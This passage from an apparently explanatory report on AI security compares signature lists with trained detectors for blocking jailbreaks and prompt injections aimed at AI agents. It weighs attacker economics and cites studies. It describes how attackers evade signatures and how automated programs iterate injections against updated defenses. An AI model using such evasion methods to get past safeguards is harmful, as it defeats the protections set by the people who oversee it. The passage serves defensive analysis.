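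None of this works for a model that people can download and run themselves. As it becomes cheaper to develop a model of a given ability, more developers can build one, and some will protect it poorly. AISI therefore describes strong safeguards on the leading models as a way to give governments and companies time to prepare for the same abilities becoming widely available.

### The case for signatures

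Checking an exact signature takes very little computation compared with these alternatives, just one short calculation and a lookup in a list. It also almost never blocks harmless text, whereas PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half in Ma and colleagues' tests.

Signatures are also easy to explain and correct. When one causes a false alarm, the operator can see which entry matched and delete it. Correcting a trained classifier usually means retraining it, which may change how it classifies other inputs. Analysts can also identify the attack from an exact match, so they can look for the same text in other accounts and share it with other companies.

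The value of this depends on what real attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues brought together people from industry and universities for *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). They could not identify a single real-world attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Attackers on a network usually cannot see the detector's internals or send it test queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group for the view that the most practical attacks on network detectors are simple, blind changes that require no knowledge of the model.

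This is a good argument against spending heavily on defenses that only a white-box attacker would test. It is a weaker argument for signatures, because a simple, blind change, such as renaming freepics.exe, can get past an exact signature. Attackers can also adapt without gradients, and since 2022 language models have made this much easier. The attacker in *AutoDojo* needed only paid access to a language model, somewhere to post text that the agent would read, and a way to count how often the attack worked.

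A better argument for signatures is that old methods often still work. The 10-minute jailbreak in AISI's comparison was already public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack for which defenses already exist. These results come from tests, so they show what attackers could reuse rather than how often they do. Palo Alto Networks' records are closer to incident data. Its existing products detected all the AI-related malware samples it found on customers' computers.

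Some defenders would gain little from a signature for a well-known attack, because their model already resists it. Ma and colleagues' static injection succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, even with no defense in place. Signatures are most useful in the days after a new attack becomes public, before developers can train their models against it.

Signatures also save little computing time when attacks are a small share of requests. Suppose a company receives 10,000 attacks among 10 million requests in a day, and 90% of the attacks are exact copies of known ones. A signature list blocks 9,000 attacks, but the more compute-intensive guard still has to screen the other 9,991,000 requests. The list mainly saves analysts time, because they have 1,000 attacks left to study instead of 10,000.

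### When expert attacks spread

The remaining 1,000 attacks are likely to include the ones that matter most, because a list of old jailbreaks will miss people who can invent new ones. This hardly matters for spam, where a few clever messages do little damage. But when the threat is weapons or an attack on a power grid, one capable attacker could do more harm than everyone who copies old jailbreaks combined.

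Skilled attackers' methods also reach people who could not have invented them. If one expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. If the jailbreak spreads as a fixed text, defenders can also get a copy and block it. Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine was harder to deal with because it let other virus writers make new variants.

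Automated attack programs can do the same for prompt injection. Ma and colleagues released their program with a library of injections for different models and defenses, so that developers could test their systems. Developers can add all of these injections to a signature list, but anyone with the program can run another six rounds against the updated defense.
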